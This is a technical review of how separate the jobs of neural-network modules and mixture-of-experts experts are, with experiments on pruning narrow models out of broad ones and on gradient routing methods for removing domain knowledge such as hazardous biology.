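*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an ideal modular network, in which each group of neurons performs a single sub-task that no other group performs and that the overall task depends on. Most real networks probably fall between this ideal and a fully mixed network, so researchers need ways to measure how separate the jobs are.

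### Measures and their blind spots

The most direct measure, used in the table, is how deleting a part affects each task. It can mislead because a deletion can break a network even when the deleted part carries no information about any task. Suppose an expert outputs 5 for every input. The later layers were trained with that 5 as an input, so every task may fail without it. Replacing the expert's output with its average, which is also 5, would change nothing, showing that the failures didn't come from lost information. Deletion can also fail to reveal an expert's job if another expert can do it too.

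Researchers can choose a job and learn a weight mask to find the weights that do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and train an on-off switch for each weight, using examples of only one task and a penalty for leaving weights on. The weights that stay on form a sub-network for that task.

Two tasks' sub-networks can look separate or shared depending on how one measures the overlap. If addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 380, and 80 serve both, the shared weights are 20% of the 400 in use but 80% of those addition needs. Csordás and colleagues calculate both ratios but rely mainly on how much accuracy falls when they apply the mask or its inverse.

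Masks have the opposite weakness to deletion. They can find a job that the network never did, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, note that masks can uncover working sub-networks even in networks with random weights, though masks on trained networks performed much better. Retraining an output layer carries the same risk. In their setup, a new output layer gave excellent accuracy even when the weights below it were random, so they had to restrict the signal to five neurons to learn anything about the trained weights.

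Clustering the connections requires no tasks at all. Researchers sort neurons into groups so that the strongest connections fall inside groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

If two connections inside groups each have a weight of 2 and two connections between groups each have a weight of 1, C is (4 + 4)/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. An ordinary image classifier, split into two groups, had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

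*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, but this need not mean that the clusters have distinct jobs. In experiments with random training data, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruning raised clusterability only because it left fewer connections. Csordás and colleagues also object that neurons can simply pass signals along. Two tasks may use the same neurons but different weights, and clustering the neurons would miss this difference.

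The easiest way to measure specialisation in a mixture of experts is to compare which experts the router chooses for each domain. If six of the eight experts used most for chemistry are also among the eight used most for law, the two domains share six of ten distinct experts, an overlap of 60%. But routing is only correlational, and a router can send chemistry to expert A and law to expert B even if the two experts compute nearly the same function. High overlap is also inconclusive, because different neurons inside one expert may respond to chemistry and to law. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that more precise measures of specialisation exist but are hard to interpret.

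### Small networks with known jobs

In a small artificial task, researchers know which jobs the network has to do, so they can check whether different parts do them. Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary networks, with no built-in modules, to add or multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle. With only the weights used for addition switched on, a feed-forward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

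Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder could have done both, but the networks learned addition twice. Deleting the weights for the first sum from a feed-forward network cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the deletion was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the jobs are.

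Spare capacity seems to encourage this duplication. In another experiment, the team trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. Each task needed a new first layer but could have reused the rest. The network mostly used fresh weights for each task until none were left. If scientific models behave the same way, a large model with separate inputs for crystals and molecules might learn some of the same chemistry twice, and deleting one copy would leave the other.

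Ordinary networks can also develop separate functions without built-in modules. In image classifiers trained on ten classes, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered mainly for recognizing one class. When they removed the weights specific to airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly.

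The networks in these experiments had no modules, so they leave open whether adding modules would make the jobs more separate. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with about 20,000 models. Their tasks consisted of 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each rule is a different weighted sum of two numbers, and an extra input identifies the rule to apply. The modular models had exactly one module per rule, so a perfect division of labour was always possible. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

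- a single network without modules
- modules with learned routing that depends on the numbers and the rule
- modules with a learned router that receives only the rule
- modules that the researchers assigned to rules in advance

The assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. Modules with learned routing usually beat the single network, but often only by a small margin, and they did not learn to use one module per rule. Hiding the numbers from the router improved specialisation only slightly. With few rules, the single network often did as well as the modular ones or better.

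Some modules in the learned designs did little work while others handled several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure this by

collapse = 1 − R × (share of work done by the least-used module),

where R is the number of modules. With four modules, the least used of which does 5% of the work, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. The problem grew worse as the number of rules increased. Random routing scores 0, the best possible value, because every module does an equal share of every rule. An evenly spread load is therefore no evidence that the modules do different jobs.

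Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings for all their models, so careful tuning or a load-balancing penalty might narrow the gap. Still, the modules failed to specialise even under unusually favourable conditions, with unlimited data, clearly distinct rules and the right number of modules. Scientific domains overlap much more than these rules do.

### How separate does the wiring have to be?

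Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied how connected two modules were. Each module had 25 neurons and received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needed only to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

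They connected the modules with a fraction p of all possible connections. A standard measure of structural modularity for this network is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear. At p = 0.1, Q is about 0.41, which most researchers would call very modular. Yet even above 0.4 the modules specialised only weakly, and all three measures of specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. In Béna and Goodman's earlier version, with 100 neurons per module, two of the three measures began to rise only when the modules had fewer than 1% of the possible connections.

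The modules specialised much more when each was given its own digit. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. They did not specialise when the two digits were often equal, because knowing one digit then helped to predict the other. Domains that share much of their chemistry, such as molecules and molecular crystals, may be hard to separate for the same reason.

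Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single example. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information. The experts in a transformer have far more contact than these modules, because attention layers pass information between tokens throughout the network. Two modules of 25 neurons are a very simplified model of a large mixture, but the result is a reason to doubt that separate weights are enough to make experts specialise.

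Designers can instead reward separation during training. Golechha and colleagues subtracted a multiple of clusterability from the usual loss, using groups they had chosen arbitrarily in advance. They report that this made the model's circuits smaller, meaning it needed fewer connections to recognise a given class of image.

They also report some specialisation. They tested four groups in an image classifier by switching off one group at a time, then leaving only one on. One group could recognise deer almost completely on its own, and the rest recognised deer poorly without it. After similar training, GPT-2, a small language model, needed only one or two of its four groups for most examples, whereas an ordinary version needed three or four for a large fraction of them.

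A later paper, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), disagrees, claiming that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and fails to give groups meaningful roles. Smaller circuits can't settle whether the groups specialise, because a model with fewer connections between groups can have small circuits whatever jobs the groups do. The deer result is better evidence, but it concerns one class in a simple classifier.

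*Sparse Competition during Training* rewards a network for using its parts separately instead of wiring them separately. One objective concentrates each input on a few groups of neurons, and another favors using different groups for different inputs. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, and the groups' activity came to correlate with the classes of the inputs, though such a correlation is weaker evidence of separate jobs than a deletion test. EMO also changes how a model uses its parts, by making a document's tokens draw on a common pool of experts during training.

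### Word types, subjects and writing style

In large language models, some of the clearest routing patterns follow the type of word rather than the topic. For example, the standard mixture that EMO's developers trained had experts for prepositions and proper names. In OpenMoE, an early open mixture, routing depended on the token itself and very little on its context.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that this holds mainly in the early layers. They put the word "apple" into everyday text and into text about programming. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word activated many of the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE had not trained long enough to develop this dependence on context.

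Their explanation starts from the router itself. A token reaches the router as a list of features, h, and the router multiplies it by a matrix P to get a score for each expert:

scores = Ph.

Tokens with similar features must therefore get similar scores, but tokens with very different features can also get similar scores. Suppose the router scores expert 1 by a token's first feature and expert 2 by its second, and ignores the third. The tokens (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) then get identical scores. Wang and colleagues found both patterns in five models. Texts from different domains often go to different experts because the texts' features differ, and this can happen without any expert specializing in a domain.

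The same reasoning suggests why load balancing can weaken specialisation. Features shared by all the tokens in a batch push those tokens towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a router trained to spread the load learns to ignore these shared features. In a batch of only a few documents, they may include the subject. The router in gpt-oss-20b did partly suppress shared features, but Wang and colleagues did not train new models to test how balancing affects specialisation.

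Routing also reflects how a text is written. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 different language models, and measured which experts processed them in three mixtures. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different questions did, so the experts did not correspond to individual problems. But all the texts were mathematics, so the experiment does not rule out a division between broader subjects, such as mathematics and medicine. Wang and colleagues' comparison of mathematical and general web text is consistent with such a division.

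Another of their experiments shows that the result of a deletion test depends on the test text. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four subjects, but it rose substantially when the test text also included answers to the prompts. A safety test that used only prompts could therefore miss experts that the model needs to write its answers.

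### Domain neurons in mixed experts

An expert contains many neurons, so it can look mixed even if its individual neurons are specialized. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study single neurons in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In their analysis, a neuron's importance to a domain depends on how strongly it responds to text from that domain, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how strongly its output affects the next layer.

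Zhou and colleagues examined six language models on text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They selected the 6.25% of neurons most important to each domain. The sets selected from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, while sets for different domains overlapped by 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The models therefore have neurons that are important mainly for particular domains, along with a smaller set that is important for several.

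These neurons are spread unevenly over the experts. For each domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. Together, these experts contained 66–83% of such neurons. The router also tended to send a domain's tokens to the experts rich in its neurons, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the models. (The paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71.)

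This arrangement explains how experts can partly specialize by domain without being separable. Suppose expert A has 40 chemistry neurons and 10 law neurons, and expert B has the reverse. A router that sends most chemistry inputs to A reflects a real difference between the experts, but deleting A would remove a fifth of the law neurons and leave a fifth of the chemistry neurons in B.

Some of these neurons may be specific to a text's format rather than its subject. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons for multiple-choice questions and open-ended text in the same subject or language overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for samples in the same format. Some neurons identified as medical using exam questions may therefore be specific to the exam format.

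Deletion experiments support the view that the selected neurons matter. Zhou and colleagues found that models rely on a domain's top neurons. They also removed half of the neurons from the experts in Qwen3. When they used text from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the pruned model scored 4.0 on programming problems. When they used only five domains of open-ended text, it scored 66.8 with the same number of neurons. The choice of neurons affects what the model can do, but this result doesn't show that any neuron serves only one domain.

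Experts can also change internally while the routing pattern stays stable. In OLMoE, another open mixture-of-experts model, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed between successive checkpoints of pre-training, with a median correlation of 0.99. The ranking of individual neurons was less stable, with a median correlation of 0.94 between successive checkpoints and a correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last. After pre-training, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages hardly changed either ranking. A developer who wants experts to correspond to domains would probably have to arrange this during pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, before the rankings settle.

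### Why scientific routers look easier to interpret

Some scientific models have routing patterns that are much easier to describe than those of language models. In atomistic models, element-based routers treat chemically similar elements alike. In MoE-POT, a model for physical equations, the router weights identify which dataset an input comes from almost perfectly. These findings are compatible with the evidence from language models.

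The difference comes partly from the router's input. An element-based router receives only the element, so any pattern it learns is a pattern among elements, which people can describe using the periodic table. A language model's router receives features that combine the word, its context and, in later layers, information about the words the model is about to produce, and people have no comparable table for those features.

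Experts can also specialize in a way that is easy to interpret but does not follow domains. Chemical elements play much the same role in a structure as word types do in a text. An expert for carbon, like an expert for prepositions, is easy to describe but works in almost every domain.

As with MoE-POT, router weights can identify an equation even when several equations use the same experts. Deleting the experts that one equation uses could then harm performance on the others.

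## Can a narrow model be cut out of a broad one?

A developer who wants a narrow model could train a broad one, then keep only the parts that one domain needs. This makes sense if broad training teaches the narrow skill better than narrow training does, and if the parts that hold the skill work without the rest. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines both conditions, mostly in networks without experts. EMO, the language model whose router picks a pool of experts for each document, was designed to make the cutting easier.

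### When a narrow skill needs broader data

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from parities. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has control bits, which select a skill, and task bits, to which the network applies it. Suppose skill A is the parity of the first two task bits, skill B is the parity of the last two, and the task bits are 1, 0, 1, 1:

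| Control bits | Skill | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | A | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | B | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | A and B combined | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The combined answer is also the parity of the two simple answers, 1 and 0, so a network that has learned A and B has little left to learn.

In the main experiment, each of four simple skills used 4 of 64 task bits, and the composite skill used all 16 of those bits. A parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) is hard to learn directly because knowing 15 of the 16 bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, compared with none of 40 trained on the composite skill alone.

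Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, even with about the same number of weights. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite skill without a second layer to combine the results, so broader data must also help in some other way.

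The "broad" data in this experiment contained only the four components of the composite skill, so the result supports teaching a model the prerequisites of its task. A model of catalysts might need data on simpler molecules, but this result doesn't suggest that it needs unrelated data such as court opinions.

Michaud and colleagues also caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. In many domains, developers can train good narrow models on narrow data alone. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a large body of text.

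### Skills that share neurons

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three simple skills and a composite. They wanted to see whether they could remove the second composite skill from a trained network while keeping the first.

They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the first composite skill, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons. Accuracy on the skill they wanted to keep usually fell quickly. Another 1,000 training steps could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived.

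A little training also often restored part of the unwanted skill, even after the team had deleted as many neurons as it could without harming the wanted one. Some neurons mattered for nearly every skill in both families. The overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks deletion removed the unwanted skill permanently.

Group-sparsity training gave a cleaner separation. It continues training on the wanted skill alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

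λ Σ √(Σ θᵢ²).

The inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron and the outer sum over all neurons. Suppose the squared weights of two neurons add up to 25. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is √25 = 5 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 × √12.5, or about 7.1, if the two share it equally. Minimising the penalty therefore tends to pack a skill into few neurons and shrink the rest to zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not recover the second skill no matter how many they deleted.

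### Pruning or distillation?

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained one, called the teacher. Michaud and colleagues compared both methods with training a small network from scratch.

On images of handwritten digits, the narrow task was to classify even digits with at least 97% accuracy. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons. Pruning it, with or without the group-sparsity penalty, took fewer training examples to produce a network of a given size than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The penalty was very sensitive to its settings, and pruning hard at the start and then retraining without the penalty often worked best.

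The language-model experiment, in which the narrow task was to predict the text of Python programs, had a similar result. Michaud and colleagues pruned a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion weights and retrained it on Python. The pruned model had a lower loss than models of the same size that were trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama on the same amount of Python data. Plain pruning and then retraining also seemed more efficient than group-sparsity training, unlike in the parity task. The comparison doesn't count the data Llama was originally trained on, so it applies to a developer who already has a general model.

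After enough retraining, models pruned at random did about as well as models that had lost their lowest-scoring parts (in one pair, the losses were about 1.300 and 1.301). This suggests that pruning did not succeed by finding the Python neurons. Knowledge of Python may have been spread through the whole network, or the scores may have been poor. Deleting each part of a language model in turn to test its effect takes too long, so the team estimated the scores from gradients. The estimates tracked the true effect of deletion well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for the channels that carry information between layers (0.05).

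Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit networks on odd digits or the Python models on other text. The two experiments therefore show how to make a model small and good at one task, but not whether the model has lost its other abilities.

How easily a narrow model can be cut out of a general one may depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate circuits, a developer should be able to copy the few that a task needs. Michaud and colleagues point out that if its ability comes from a single unified algorithm instead, a narrow model as strong as the general one could be hard to make.

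### How EMO groups its experts

Michaud and colleagues tried to separate skills after training, whereas Wang and colleagues built EMO so that related skills would share experts from the start. Wang and colleagues assume that the words in a document usually concern one domain.

For each document, the router's scores for each expert are averaged over all the tokens, and the d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool. Every token must then choose its experts from this pool. Take a document of two tokens, a model with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

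| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. A standard mixture would send token 2 to expert 4, but EMO sends it to expert 2, which therefore learns from more of this document.

Wang and colleagues draw the pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts up to all of them. In a shorter training run with the pool fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 32 experts per layer, but 33.6 with all 128. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

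The usual load-balancing penalty would conflict with the pools, so Wang and colleagues calculate the balance over many documents instead of a few. Each document can then use mainly a few experts, as long as the documents together use all of them.

### What EMO's subsets keep

EMO has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared by all tokens, and eight run at a time. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same design on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase.

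To extract a subject, they run a few example questions through the model, rank the experts in each layer by their average router score and keep the highest. A single prompt containing several worked examples can be enough. These are the scores without further training:

| Test | Standard mixture, all experts | EMO, all 128 | EMO, 32 | EMO, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
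| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Nine other multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | – | – |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | – | – |

Across the tests, EMO lost about 1 point with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%, while the standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. On GSM8K, the standard mixture fell to 4.9 with half of its experts, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*.

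A 3-point loss on MMLU is more serious than it sounds, because guessing gets 25% on its four-option questions. Subsets of 32 experts keep about 92% of EMO's lead over guessing, and subsets of 16 keep about 84%. The pools also make the full model slightly worse. It scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard mixture on four of the five tests, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the mixture.

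Wang and colleagues also compared EMO's subsets with models of equal memory trained from scratch, in shorter runs of 130 billion tokens. The subsets of 32 experts matched or beat a standard mixture with 32 experts, and the subsets of eight matched or beat a dense model of the same size. The models trained from scratch did better only in MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects, as one would expect if each subset covers only part of what the full model learned. The models trained from scratch used the same broad data as EMO, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained only on biology, for example, would have done as well as a subset.

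A developer may be able to add some of this structure to an existing model. Wang and colleagues took a standard mixture-of-experts model that had been trained on a trillion tokens and introduced document pools only in the final phase of training. Cutting the resulting model to 32 experts lowered its MMLU score from 42.3 to 38.8, a loss of 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts separately, then used them to replace the originals in the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the retrained subset alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to experts that had not been retrained. They call this a preliminary test.

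### Standard mixtures can be cut down too

Other teams have removed half the experts from standard mixtures with little loss in the chosen domain. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and 256 routed experts per layer. They used 25 mathematics problems to choose which experts to keep, and the pruned model scored 79.2 on competition mathematics, against 77.1 for the full model. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with half its experts scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full model.

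The method of choosing experts explains part of the disagreement with EMO's baseline. Dong and colleagues multiply the router's weight for an expert by the size of the expert's output and give more importance to tokens that the layer changes a lot. When they kept only 64 experts, the model scored 72.8 on competition mathematics with this method and 2.7 with ranking by router weights alone. But Wang and colleagues tried the same method on their standard mixture-of-experts model, and small subsets of experts still did badly.

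Spare capacity may also matter. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four models for biomedical work. A Qwen3.6 model with 256 experts per layer kept nearly all of its performance on written tasks after half its experts were removed. GPT-OSS, with 32 larger experts, lost more, especially on classification. The number of experts can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' mixture has 128, as many as the Qwen3 model that Yamaguchi and colleagues pruned successfully. The studies also differ in model size, training and tests.

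EMO's advantage is therefore clearest for small subsets. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) pruned the same Qwen3.6 model for programming. With half the experts, the model solved 89.6% of one set of Python problems, compared with 89.0% for the full model, but its score on another set fell by 4.5 points. With a quarter of the experts, it solved only 78.7% of the first set.

### Smaller is not the same as narrower

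All these experiments test extraction, but a subset that does its own job well may still contain knowledge of other subjects. Wang and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, reports no test of a subset on the subjects it was supposed to leave out.

There are reasons to expect each subset to keep a good deal of ability outside its subject. Each of the 16 subjects gets a quarter of the experts, so an expert belongs to four subsets on average and the subsets must overlap. Every subset also keeps the attention layers and the shared expert. A subset of 32 experts has roughly 3.6 billion weights, over three times as many as the general-purpose Llama model that Michaud and colleagues pruned.

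Dong and colleagues did run the missing test on DeepSeek-R1. They chose half of the experts for one domain and tested the result on others:

| Experts chosen for | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Agent tasks | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (all experts) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
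| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

The science model kept 84% of the full model's mathematics score and 82% of its medical score, although nobody had chosen its experts for either subject. Two of the three models lost almost all ability to do agent tasks, in which the model operates a computer. The developer doesn't control which abilities survive, so this method would not produce a science model without medical knowledge.

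Jha's programming model also became narrower, but only to a degree. With half the experts removed, its perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0, while its perplexity on code hardly changed. A model with a perplexity of 12 can still predict ordinary language fairly well. Jha had also included 30% general text in the data used to choose the experts, which would have helped preserve general abilities. Pruning need not make a model narrower if all of that data is general. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that about half of the experts can be removed without lowering performance across a wide range of subjects.

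An obvious way to get a narrower model is to keep the experts that matter more for the chosen domain than for anything else. Jha tested this by ranking experts by

importance for programming / importance for general text.

Suppose expert A has an importance of 10 for both programming and general text, and expert B has 2 for programming and 0.5 for general text. Their ratios of programming to general importance are 1 and 4, so this method keeps B and deletes A, even though A contributes five times as much to programming. Jha found that programming ability fell as this ratio replaced plain importance in the ranking, because much of that ability came from experts that also matter for general text.

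Cutting out single neurons would be more precise than cutting out whole experts, but domains share neurons as well as experts. In the six mixtures that Zhou and colleagues examined, 60–72% of the neurons most important to one domain were also among the most important to another. A developer would have to keep most of these shared neurons for the narrow model to work.

Distillation and training from scratch may therefore produce narrower models than pruning, even though they need more data. Pruning was efficient in Michaud and colleagues' experiments because the small model kept trained weights, but unwanted abilities can come with those weights. A distilled model starts from random weights and learns only from its training data and the teacher's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first suppresses the unwanted skill in the teacher, then trains a fresh student on the teacher's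 outputs and tests how quickly the skill returns. A student can still learn unwanted knowledge from its training text. For example, a model distilled on Python programs could learn some biology from the comments and variable names in bioinformatics code.

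## Does removing a module remove the capability?

Removing a module removes a capability only if the knowledge behind it is stored only in that module. Ordinary training does nothing to confine knowledge to one module, because each example can change every weight that affected the prediction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to control this, using a label on each piece of training data to determine which weights it can update.

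### Choosing which weights learn

Suppose a model has one core weight, c, and one module weight, m, and predicts (c + m)x. General training has set c to 1, and m is still 0. The model then trains on a virology example with x = 1 and a target of 2. Both weights affect the prediction equally, so ordinary training raises them together until c is 1.5 and m is 0.5. If an operator deletes m, the model predicts 1.5 and keeps half of what it learned from the example.

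Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask, a number that depends on the example's label. If the core's mask is 0 for virology examples, training on them changes only the module's weight, m. In this case m rises to 1, and deleting it returns the prediction to 1. The mask affects only weight updates, so each example still passes through the whole network and the module can build on what the core has already learned.

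Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws the image from them. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A separate network that received only the last 16 numbers learned to redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time. This result is stronger than it may seem because a network trained on one set of digits can normally redraw the other quite well.

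The method also affects unlabelled data. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning for one word, "California", to a single internal feature. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that feature also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They call this absorption, meaning that once labelled examples have made one part of the network responsible for a subject, related examples tend to train that part too.

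### When some labels are missing

The usual standard for removal is data filtering, which leaves a domain's data out of training. Its weakness is that someone has to find all that data. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually targets, so using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A filter that flagged fewer documents would discard less data but miss more of the targets.

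The same paper, from December 2025, presents a version of gradient routing called SGTM, for selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the domain to be removed, and it treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the domain changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, which trains the other weights to manage without them.
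- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The SGTM team tested missing labels by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it the remaining weights had learned:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens).

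When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the module was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or 0.7%. Data filtering always has 100% leakage, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With module removal, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

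Absorption seems to be the reason. When the team ran Spanish text through a trained model without masks, the text produced larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others. But Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English.

A harder test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It was also better than the strictly filtered model at the neighbouring subjects. SGTM and the weak filter used the same labels, but articles about medicine contain a good deal of biology, which the weakly filtered model was free to learn. In the SGTM model, the reserved weights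 probably absorbed some of it.

The model trained with SGTM needed roughly 5% more compute than an ordinary one to reach the same general ability, and it finished training slightly worse at general text than the models trained on filtered data.

In a relearning test, the team measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The SGTM and strictly filtered models both needed 92 million tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal features on the unwanted subject, needed only 13 million. SGTM's slightly weaker general ability may explain part of its resistance to relearning. In the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same general ability.

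### How much the core may learn

In GRAM, from July 2026, the main setting is the probability p that a batch of domain text updates the core as well as the domain's module. In the example with c and m, the core's expected share of what the model learns from virology is

p / (1 + p).

The core learns none of the capability at p = 0, a third at p = 0.5, and half at p = 1, as it does in ordinary training. Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes only the strictest case, p = 0.

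The compute ratio shows what p does to a model. To calculate it, Roland and colleagues fit the joint model's learning curve with

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and L is the loss. They use the curve to convert a loss into a number of steps, then divide by the number for the joint model's final loss.

If A = 30, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.25, a joint model trained for 10,000 steps has a final loss of 30/10 = 3. If a modular model has a loss of 3.3, the joint model reached that loss after (30/3.3)⁴, or about 6,830 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.68. A loss of 3.6 gives a ratio of 0.48. A loss only 10% higher than the joint model's therefore lowers the compute ratio by about a third. On a flatter curve, with α = 0.1, it would lower the ratio by more than 60%.

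Roland and colleagues varied p on their children's stories, where GRAM had to keep some topics and remove others. These are the compute ratios:

| p | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

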